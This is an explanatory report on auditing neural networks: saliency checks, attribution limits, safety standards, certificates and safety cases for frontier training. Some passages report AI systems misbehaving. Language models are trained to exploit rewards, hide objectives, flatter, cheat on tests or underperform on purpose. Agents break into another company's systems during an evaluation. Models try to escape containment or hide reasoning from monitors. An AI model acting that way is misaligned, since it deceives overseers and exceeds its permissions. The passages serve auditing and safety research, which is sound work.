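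Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one. After randomisation, its scores switched unpredictably between positive and negative, but the outline of the object remained visible, so a person could easily have missed that the explanation had changed completely. The outline comes from multiplying the gradient by the picture itself. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of LRP amounts to the same multiplication in certain networks, so auditors should be equally careful with its heatmaps.

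Later studies disputed how much the tests show. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that don't modify the gradients react to random weights, but its results depended partly on how the researchers drew them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the pictures. It used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed.

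The objection is good, because almost any method's heatmap of a picture with only one object will fall on that object, as with BSI's cropped traffic signs. But it doesn't make guided backpropagation usable as audit evidence, because on ordinary pictures, which are the ones an auditor has, the method still gave much the same heatmap for a trained network and a random one. Passing the original test also shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights, not that it is correct.

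### Why a score doesn't predict behaviour

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a particular feature, such as a ruler in an image, wants to know how the output would change if that feature were fainter or absent. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular attribution methods can't reliably answer such questions. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for an input and the average output for the baseline inputs it is compared with. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

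The problem is already visible with one feature. Let x be how clearly the ruler shows, from 0 (invisible) to 1, and let the baseline be 0. In the photograph, x is 0.5. Network A gives 0.2 at x = 0 and rises steadily through 0.6 at x = 0.5. Network B also starts at 0.2, climbs to 0.8 at x = 0.4, and is on its way down when it passes 0.6 at x = 0.5. A complete method has to give the ruler the same score in both:

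0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

But a slightly clearer ruler would raise A's output and lower B's. A score of zero is no more reliable, because an output could rise from 0.2, fall back to 0.2 at x = 0.5, and still be changing there.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the auditor's question as a hypothesis test between two possible behaviours near the photograph. Someone who sees only the score has some chance of recognising each behaviour correctly. For the least favourable networks, these two chances add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about, and that the networks be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with different behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and for linear models the scores are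 correct.

This is a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't prove that the scores are wrong for any particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did better on some tabular datasets, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about a whole ruler, although the theorem also covers groups of pixels.

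Their alternative is to query the network directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the auditor wants to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Each random trial then has at least a 40% chance of revealing such an effect, and five trials reveal it with a probability of

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

For ten pixels that may act together, such as a small watermark, the number of trials rises to roughly 20,000. A computer can run that many, but the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels and is higher for networks that react more sharply.

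Explanations may not be stable across networks when features occur together. If every photograph with a ruler also has a blue cloth under the patient's arm, one trained network may rely on the ruler and another, equally accurate, on the cloth. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, concludes that a ranking that puts every pair of such features in order can't be both faithful and stable. If it stays the same for both networks, it must be wrong about one of them. This matters little to an auditor who examines one fixed file, but the maker can't reuse the explanation after retraining the app.

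### When the maker supplies the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish between cooperative and adversarial uses of explanations. A company that builds a skin-cancer system with the doctors who will use it wants its explanations to be as helpful as possible. A bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the customer can't contest. The lesion app's maker would be in the bank's position during an audit, because it wants to pass.

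A provider can pick whichever explanation suits it without falsifying anything, because one prediction can have many explanations. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same prediction by a model that estimated a person's income from 12 facts. According to SHAP, the first fact contributed strongly, while a method called DiCE gave the greatest weight to the ninth. On a well-known set of credit data, they found for each person more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if …". Each method also has settings that change the result.

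The provider can also choose the model. Two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions for diabetes data had different explanations even where they agreed. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same type of classifier trained on random labels. LIME and SHAP explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, because both methods run the network on artificial inputs. The maker could train the lesion network to ignore rulers whenever an image contains grey squares, without changing its answers to real photographs.

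An auditor can partly solve this problem by fixing the method and its settings in advance, then running it on the released weights instead of accepting the maker's heatmaps. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that there are principled ways to choose some settings. But the maker still chooses among many equally accurate networks, and an outsider could hardly prove that it chose one because of the explanations it produces. Their experiments also used tabular data rather than photographs, where a person can at least see whether a heatmap falls on the mole. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

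### Networks small enough to read

Another approach is to build a network that people can understand without a separate explanation method. One example is the 19-neuron lane-keeping controller from BSI's 2021 workshop, whose neurons researchers could interpret one by one. It is a neural circuit policy, a type of network modelled on the threadworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons and their connections biologists have mapped completely. The researchers copied wiring patterns from the worm, gave each artificial neuron more complex behaviour than usual, and connected only some of the neurons to each other. The controller also handled noisy images better than earlier deep networks.

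The controller's 19 neurons, however, receive only 32 numbers, which conventional image networks compute from each camera picture, as Berghoff and colleagues describe in the 2022 white paper. An auditor can follow how the controller turns those numbers into a steering command. But to find out whether one of them stands for the edge of the lane or the shadow of a crash barrier, the auditor would have to understand the image networks, which are as hard to interpret as any others. The researchers trained both parts together, so nothing forced the 32 numbers to correspond to things people have names for.

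A lesion app built this way would have the same gap. The readable part might raise p when the seventh number is high, and the auditor would need to know whether that number measures an irregular border or the presence of a ruler. The maker could train the front end to output features that dermatologists use, such as asymmetry and colour. An auditor could then check part of the explanation with an ordinary performance test, by comparing each feature with doctors' ratings, but the network might lose useful clues that doctors have never named.

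### Looking inside language models

Researchers are now trying to find hidden behaviour in language models from their internal numerical values. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The exercise showed that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often, and the same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

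*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by Anthropic researchers, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that the investigation could be repeated thousands of times. The study used 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The versions covered every combination of behaviour, two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

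With only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. The tool used another AI model to write many varied text openings, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. These continuations sometimes revealed what the model had learned to hide.

Tools that used internal values did less well. Sparse autoencoders, which break these values down into features that people can often label, helped little overall. They did raise the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 on a model biased against AI regulation, because features connected with regulation prompted the agent to ask about it. In another case, the features pointed to programming problems, but the agent still failed to discover that the model was cheating on programming tests. Activation oracles, which are language models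 trained to describe another model's internal values in words, did better. But on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, the agent did worse on average with the internal tools than with conversation alone.

These rates matter most when an auditor finds nothing. Suppose half of all models had a hidden behaviour and the agent never raised a false alarm. With the best tool, a model in which it found nothing would still have a hidden behaviour with a probability of

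0.42 / (1 + 0.42) ≈ 30%

The figure is 44% for the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2%. In practice, an auditor would also get false alarms, which the benchmark can't measure because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The auditor would also have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted by brief extra training may be easier to detect than behaviour that develops gradually. Internal access may also matter more for other faults. They cite an exercise in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

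Auditors can also read the reasoning that many language models write before answering, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### From a heatmap to an audit finding

In the horse study, the convincing evidence was that the network classified an edited picture of a Ferrari as a horse, and anyone could repeat that experiment without trusting LRP. The researchers used the heatmap to decide what to test. An auditor of the lesion app can use heatmaps in the same way, even if the method is imperfect, because a misleading heatmap leads to only one unnecessary test.

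Suppose the heatmaps highlight the ruler. The auditor samples 300 photographs of harmless moles that the app classified correctly, adds a realistic ruler to each, and runs the app again. If 60 answers change to "malignant", the auditor can report that adding a ruler changes the answer for 20% of such photographs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 25%. If none change, the 3/n rule puts the rate below 1%. Either result supports a definite claim about the effect of rulers of that kind, provided the altered photographs look like real ones.

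No number of such tests supports the claim that the app relies only on the lesion, because the auditor can test only features someone has thought of. BSI's traffic-sign project passed its network based on heatmaps. It could have put the same signs in front of different backgrounds and counted the changed answers, which would at least have put an upper bound on the influence of those backgrounds.

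## Can a system that contains a neural network be shown to be safe?

Adding rulers to 300 photographs shows how the lesion app reacts to rulers, but not whether relying on the app could harm a patient. Safety assurance means giving justified confidence that a system won't cause unacceptable harm. It covers the whole system, including the code that rejects blurred photographs, the wording of the answer and what patients do after reading it. The app could be safe even with a mediocre network if it sent every doubtful case to a doctor, and dangerous even with an excellent one if patients stopped going to check-ups because of it.

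### Safety integrity levels

Engineers had a method for judging whole systems long before they used neural networks. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, applies to equipment such as the shutdown system of a chemical reactor. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and the level a system needs depends on the risk. Suppose the pressure in the reactor rises too high once in 10 years, and the operator accepts one explosion in 20,000 years. Each time the pressure rises, the shutdown may fail with a probability of at most

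p = (1/20,000) / (1/10) = 0.0005

For systems that act only occasionally, SIL 1 allows a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level divides these limits by ten. The reactor needs SIL 3, which allows a probability between 0.0001 and 0.001.

Engineers can calculate this probability for hardware because they know from experience how often valves and sensors wear out. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. Testers can't measure very low failure rates directly, so IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become stricter as the level rises. For example, it recommends testing every branch of the code at SIL 1 and 2, and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. Engineers rely on judgement to link such methods to a failure rate.

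The four levels of ISO 26262, from A to D, work in a similar way for road vehicles. A hazard needs level D only if it could kill, arises in common driving situations and leaves the driver almost no way to avoid harm. One step down on any of these three scales lowers the level by one. The standard also prescribes coding rules, such as avoiding functions that call themselves.

The few loops of code that run the lesion network would satisfy most of these rules, but the app misses melanomas because of the network's weights. These errors resemble design faults in that the same photograph always gets the same wrong answer, but across many patients they occur at a steady rate, like hardware failures. A 5% miss rate would fall within the range for SIL 1, but software can't be assigned a SIL on a measured error rate alone, because the developer must also follow the prescribed methods. In their 2021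 white paper, Berghoff and colleagues concluded that IEC 61508 is not fully applicable to AI systems.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the standard's software part, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of architectural techniques. The table gives no recommendation at SIL 1 and marks the technique "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. The row covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, not a network that classifies photographs, and a developer may still use a "not recommended" technique after justifying the choice. The row is therefore not a ban on neural networks, though people often cite it as one. The committee wrote it before deep networks became common, so it gives little guidance on them.

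### A safety case for the lesion app

When no list of prescribed methods fits a system, its developer can argue that the particular system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Berghoff and colleagues recommend a format consisting of claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

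The arguments that link evidence to a claim are easy to neglect. Suppose a test shows that an app missed 30 of 1,000 melanomas, and the maker uses this result to claim that few patients will come to harm. The maker then has to argue that the 1,000 photographs were a random sample of those that patients take, that the released version is the tested one, and that the resulting risk stays below the limit in the risk file.

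Suppose the maker's main claim is that when adults use the app to photograph a mole at home, it seriously harms at most 40 people per million photographs. The table outlines the supporting claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Can an auditor settle it by classical methods? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker looked for hazards systematically and set limits before testing | Risk file with dates and signatures | Yes, but not whether the list of hazards is complete |
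| The network on the phone is the tested one | Hashes and release records | Yes |
| The app analyses only sharp, bright photographs | Requirement, code and tests | Yes |
| The app misses at most 4% of melanomas | Test on a new random sample with biopsy results | Yes, for one version and one population |
| Patients understand that "benign" doesn't replace a check-up | User study and complaints | Yes |
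| Photographs in use resemble those in the test | Monitoring and follow-up of patients | Partly |
| Changes in lighting or camera don't alter the diagnosis | Tests with altered photographs, proofs for tiny changes | No, open research |
| Nobody can make a melanoma pass as benign | Attacks, supplier records, backdoor scans | No, open research |

An auditor can use classical methods to examine the structure of the whole argument, including the parts that depend on open research. If the maker supports the claim about lighting with photographs from a single clinic, the auditor can reject that step without knowing anything about neural networks.

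A long argument is also weaker than its individual steps. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of eight claims and the conclusion needs all of them, the confidence that all eight hold may be as low as

1 − 8 × 0.05 = 60%

If a safety argument depends on eight claims, each 95% likely to be true, and the doubts about them are independent, the probability that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The maker can raise this probability more by removing the need for a doubtful claim than by strengthening one that is already well supported.

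### Surrounding the network with ordinary checks

The usual way to remove a doubtful claim is to limit the operating domain, the conditions in which the system works. If the app accepts only photographs taken with three tested phone models and the flash on, the maker no longer has to argue that it is safe with every camera and lamp. A conventional program can enforce these conditions by checking the phone's model and whether the flash fired. A condition such as "no tattoos" is harder to enforce, because recognising a tattoo would probably require another network.

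Ordinary code can also limit what a network does. Suppose a network steers a car, and a monitor blocks any steering command that would push the car sideways with an acceleration above 3 metres per second squared. At speed v, a curve of radius r produces an acceleration of v²/r, so at 30 metres per second the monitor must block every curve with a radius below

30² / 3 = 300 metres

An auditor can trace the monitor's rule against violent swerves to a line of code and test it fully, whatever the network contains. But the monitor has no data on where the lane is, so it can still let the car drift into oncoming traffic.

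The same gap is worse in the lesion app. Code can check that p lies between 0 and 1, but no simple rule can detect a wrong "benign". The app can always safely withhold an answer and send the patient to a doctor, whereas an aircraft close to the ground often has no equally simple fallback.

Some developers use a detector that compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks unusual. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes this as continuous monitoring of the assumptions hidden in the data. When an alarm shows that an assumption has failed, the developer can narrow the operating domain or change the system to handle the new conditions. But the detector is often a trained network too, and the evidence that it works then has the same gaps as the evidence for the network it monitors. It can also miss a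 rare type of melanoma photographed in ordinary light.

Ullrich and colleagues don't expect formal proofs of safety for complex AI systems at this stage. They also point out that a developer can't assemble a safe system from networks that someone else has already validated, because further training for the new task changes the weights and makes the earlier results obsolete.

### When both checks fail on the same photographs

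A second fallible check can still reduce the risk. Suppose the lesion network misses 5% of melanomas, and a second network examines every photograph that the first calls benign. If it catches 90% of the missed melanomas, the share that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 0.5%. On the IEC 61508 scale, that would be an improvement from the range for SIL 1 to the range for SIL 2.

The calculation requires the second network to catch 90% of the melanomas that the first one missed, which is a different figure from the share it catches among all melanomas. The photographs that fool one network are often difficult for the other too. Out of 10,000 melanomas, the first network misses 500. Suppose 250 of those photographs are blurred, and the second network catches 90% of the sharp ones but only 10% of the blurred ones. It then catches 225 + 25 = 250, or half, and the share that gets past both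 is

0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025

or 2.5%, five times the first estimate.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different programmers made equivalent mistakes on them. Two networks trained on the same photographs have even more in common than those programs did.

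Engineers commonly assume that 1% to 10% of failures in duplicated hardware affect both units at once. An assessor who used that range for the two lesion networks would badly underestimate the risk, because in the example the second network also misses half of the lesions the first one misses.

Safety standards already require developers to look for such common causes. ISO 26262 allows a developer to meet a level D requirement with two parts that each follow the rules for level B. Alternatively, the developer may assign the full level D requirement to a monitor and develop the network without a safety level. Both options require an analysis showing that the parts are sufficiently independent. This approach works well for the steering monitor, which uses physics rather than training data, but badly for a second network.

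A stricter conventional check before the network is the better remedy for blur. Suppose the maker tightens the sharpness limit, and the app now rejects 200 of the 250 blurred photographs that the first network would miss. The second network catches 5 of the other 50, so 45 blurred photographs get past both networks, along with 25 sharp ones. The total is 70 out of 10,000, or 0.7%, and most of the improvement comes from a line of code that an auditor can read. However, many more patients have to take a second photograph or see a doctor.

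An auditor can avoid assuming independence by testing the complete app and counting the melanomas that every check misses. If 5 of 1,000 are missed, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. That excludes 2.5%, provided blurred photographs are as common in the sample as among the photographs patients take.

### New standards for machines and cars

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that gives guidance rather than requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can use existing safety standards for class I. Those standards aren't enough for class II, but developers can identify the properties the system needs and find methods to demonstrate them. Developers can't do this for class III. The report also sorts systems by how the AI affects safety, from networks that make decisions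 within a safety function to networks that ordinary barriers keep entirely separate from it.

The lesion network would belong in class II if its maker needed to show only its miss rate on ordinary photographs. If the maker also had to show that no attacker can fool it, the network would belong in class III, because no adequate method exists for showing that. A network's class therefore depends on what its maker has to show as well as on its technology. ISO and IEC began work on a successor, TS 22440, to turn the guidance into requirements.

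The car safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, but a camera system can mistake a white lorry for bright sky even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from such shortcomings. It classifies driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until there is reason to believe that few remain.

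Nobody can count unknown situations, but statisticians can estimate how often a new one will turn up. Suppose the lesion app's maker examines 10,000 photographs from patients and sorts the difficulties into kinds, such as hair, tattoos or sunburn. If 12 kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next photograph shows a kind not yet seen is roughly

12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

This rule, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, needs a random sample. It also doesn't indicate how dangerous the new kind will be.

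ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) applies both car standards to AI. The developer derives requirements for the trained model from the hazards of the vehicle, specifies the data, checks them for gaps, tests the model and monitors it on the road. An assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI, combines the results. The developer still has to choose and justify the error rates. A month earlier, Ullrich and colleagues had complained that car standards paid less attention to data and the life cycle than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both topics. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw after a limited time.

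### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has produced more detailed guidance in a series of concept papers. Its central idea is learning assurance, which assures the training process instead of the design. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the trained model meets its requirements and handles new and varied inputs sufficiently well.

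Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise how this works in practice. The developer sets quality requirements for the data and verifies the data against them, then measures the model's performance on independent data that reflect operating conditions. The developer then freezes the model and shows that moving it to the aircraft's computer hasn't made it worse. Where nobody can fully understand the model, EASA expects additional safety measures. Classical methods can audit most of these steps because they produce records and measurements.

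One objective is much harder to meet. The developer must give a quantifiable bound on generalisation, meaning how much worse the network may do on new inputs than in training. A simple bound from learning theory states that, with probability 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most

ε = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent training examples and N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. Take a tiny network with 100 weights of 8 bits each, trained on a million examples. N is 2⁸⁰⁰, and with δ = 5% the bound is 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. For a lesion network with 5 million weights of 32 bits, trained on 40,000 photographs, N is 2 to the power 160 million and ε is about 37. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, this bound is useless.

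Researchers have found tighter bounds, but a test on new data is usually far more informative for a large network. Such a test involves only one finished network, so N is 1, and 10,000 new photographs give a bound of 0.012. EASA has sponsored MLEAP, a research project on practical ways to meet the objective.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will also at first accept only networks that developers train on labelled examples before use. It will accept none in software or hardware at the two most critical levels, A and B. A developer can't claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. EASA reports in its second concept paper that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards AI based on explicit knowledge that people can read.

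The guidance is still becoming law. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA (2026) also consulted until 12 August 2026 on a third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and systems that may operate with no human user present. These additions don't solve the problem of the bound.

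### The unfinished aviation standard

ED-324 / ARP6983, the industry standard that should supply the detailed methods, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

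The draft presented in 2025 stops at level C, so a developer can't use the standard if the hazard analysis gives a higher level. It also excludes systems that continue to learn in use, information security and human factors. The committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That description fits a function if the rest of the aircraft can tolerate its errors up to a known rate. It would be a poor fit for the lesion app, where the harm also depends on whether patients believe the answer and whether anyone tries to manipulate the app.

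Bezzecchi and colleagues report a different objection from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the finished one. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of the deployed model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the domain.

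The FAA is right that a sound process can produce a bad network, but its list is only practical for networks with few inputs. If a network has five inputs, a developer can divide each input's range into 10 steps and collect data for all 100,000 combinations. The lesion network has 150,528 inputs, so the same approach would need 10^150,528 combinations.

### A trial with a cruising-altitude network

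Approval can get as far as the Level D network from Collins Aerospace, which recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation, and Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function for the trial.

Collins first gave the FAA a paper on the network's design and operating domain, the data and training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then negotiated which evidence would show compliance with the existing airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", the document it uses for questions its rules don't yet cover. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards, and the FAA did not relax the requirements for the network's level.

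The issue paper records an agreed way to show compliance but doesn't certify a finished product. Darren Cofer, one of the three people who describe the trial, works for Collins. The trial is good evidence that a regulator and a company can agree on what to require of a small network in a harmless role. It offers little support for a network whose mistakes could kill someone, because the safety argument relied mostly on the pilot and the low level.

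### Safety cases for training frontier models

The most capable general-purpose models can be dangerous as early as training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

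The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of technical measures. The first aims to train models that don't misbehave, for instance by repairing tasks that reward cheating. The second contains the model in a closed computing environment and keeps transcripts of its actions in storage that nobody can alter. The third monitors the model as it runs. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

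Several of these measures suit a classical audit. An auditor can check that the transcripts are complete and unaltered. A training run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to Bu's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. An auditor could trigger an alert, leave it unanswered and see whether the run pauses. No comparable check exists for the claim that training has produced a model without harmful aims.

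By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also described several layers of protection meant to reduce dependence on any one. During training, these include isolated virtual machines, a network cut off from the internet and monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

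The calculation for the two lesion networks also applies here. If the closed environment and the monitor each stop 99% of escape attempts, and their failures are independent, 1 in 10,000 attempts succeeds. But unlike the blurred photographs in that example, a capable model may look for weaknesses in the second check. A model skilled enough to find a gap in the environment may also be better than average at hiding its reasoning from the monitor. If the monitor caught only half of the attempts that got past the environment, 1 in 200 would succeed.

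The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about listing risks one by one, which can't cover a risk nobody thought of. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would improve the evidence, because failed attempts are more common than successful ones and can reveal a weakness before it causes harm.

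### Arguing against one's own case

People who have to write an argument that their system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In an official review published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Leveson argued in 2011 that safety engineers should therefore try to show that a system is unsafe, since its designers already believe it is safe.

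Berghoff and colleagues suggest building this opposition into the argument through counterclaims. For each claim, the assessor asks why it might be false and what evidence would show that. If the claim is "the app misses at most 4% of melanomas", an assessor might write "the test photographs are sharper than those patients take", and the maker would have to compare the two sets of photographs.

They also mention confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. A test result is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed the test. Suppose an assessor thinks the lesion app is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the maker picks the test photographs, a safe app might pass 95% of the time and an unsafe one 80%. A pass then multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and raises the probability from 50% to 54%. On a new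 random sample of photographs, a safe app might pass 90% of the time and an unsafe one 5%. A pass then multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the probability from 50% to 95%. Many easy tests can therefore provide weaker evidence than a single test that an unsafe app would probably fail.

OpenAI's guidelines include a similar remedy. Bu reports that a member of another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Mowshowitz would like the board and the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. All of these people work for or oversee the company that wants to train the model, so the dissent protects against wishful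 thinking better than against commercial pressure.

Outsiders could help with the second problem. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire, to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but objected that they were given less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

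Apollo is to assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if a model can hide its reasoning, the absence of known attempts may only mean that the monitors missed them.

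## What do certificates and audit reports attest today?

Customers and authorities rarely see the evidence behind a safety case. They see a certificate or an audit report and must infer from it what was examined. A certificate held by the lesion app's maker may cover only how the company keeps its records, not how many melanomas the app misses.

The maker could seek several certificates and audit reports. A certification company can assess how the maker manages AI against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. If the network runs on the maker's servers, an auditor can write a report based on BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4). TÜV Austria can certify the app under its own catalogue. TÜV SÜD, another inspection company, certifies the ethics of AI applications under the IEEE CertifAIEd scheme. Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial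 Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024) describes TÜV SÜD's first such certificate, for an Austrian start-up that automates customs clearance. All of these are voluntary, but to sell the app in the EU, the maker needs a medical device certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products.

| Document | Who examines | What they examine | Properties it bears on |
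|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification company | The organisation's policies, responsibilities, records and risk procedures | Traceability, risk management |
| AIC4 report | Auditor hired by the provider | The provider's controls, and what it discloses about its AI service | Traceability, risk management; disclosures on performance, robustness, security and explainability |
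| TÜV Austria certificate | TÜV Austria | Documents, staff, data and the trained model | Performance, traceability, risk management; partly robustness, security and interpretability |
| IEEE CertifAIEd certificate | An inspection company such as TÜV SÜD | The ethics of one application | Mostly outside the seven |
| Medical device certificate | Notified body | Quality management, technical documentation and clinical evidence | Safety, risk management, traceability, performance |

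### Certificates for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, much as the older ISO 9001 does for quality. The organisation sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, such as recording where data came from and assessing how a system affects people. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify any it leaves out. Two certified companies may therefore have adopted different controls, and a customer who wants to compare them needs each company's list as well as its certificate. The customer should also check the certificate's scope, because a company can have only one department certified.

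An auditor checking the lesion app's maker might ask for its procedure for approving new versions, then look for the signed approval of version 3.2. If the maker's own rules allow a miss rate of at most 4% and version 3.2 missed 6%, the auditor has found a breach. If the maker had set its limit at 15% and followed its procedure, the auditor would have much less to object to. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) points out that a certificate under this standard doesn't establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, because the standard contains no technical specification for individual systems.

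ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from July 2025, adds to the general rules for certification companies, for example on what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. This should make it harder to sell certificates based on a quick look by someone who knows little about AI. The certificate still covers the organisation.

### Assurance reports without a verdict

An audit against BSI's AIC4 produces a report rather than a certificate. AIC4 adds criteria for machine learning to C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud services. These criteria cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. A customer needs both the C5 and the AIC4 report because AIC4 builds on C5. For example, AIC4 assumes that the provider already has a risk management system and adds only that it must cover attacks specific to AI.

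As with C5, the auditor can write two types of report. For a type 1 report, the auditor checks whether the provider's controls were suitable and in place on a given date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether they worked over a period, usually by sampling. Suppose a provider claims to attack its network before every release, but skipped the attack for five of last year's 50 releases. An auditor who looks for the test reports of ten randomly chosen releases has a 69% chance of finding at least one missing. The auditor can thus confirm that the tests took place, but a test result is useful only if the attack was a good one.

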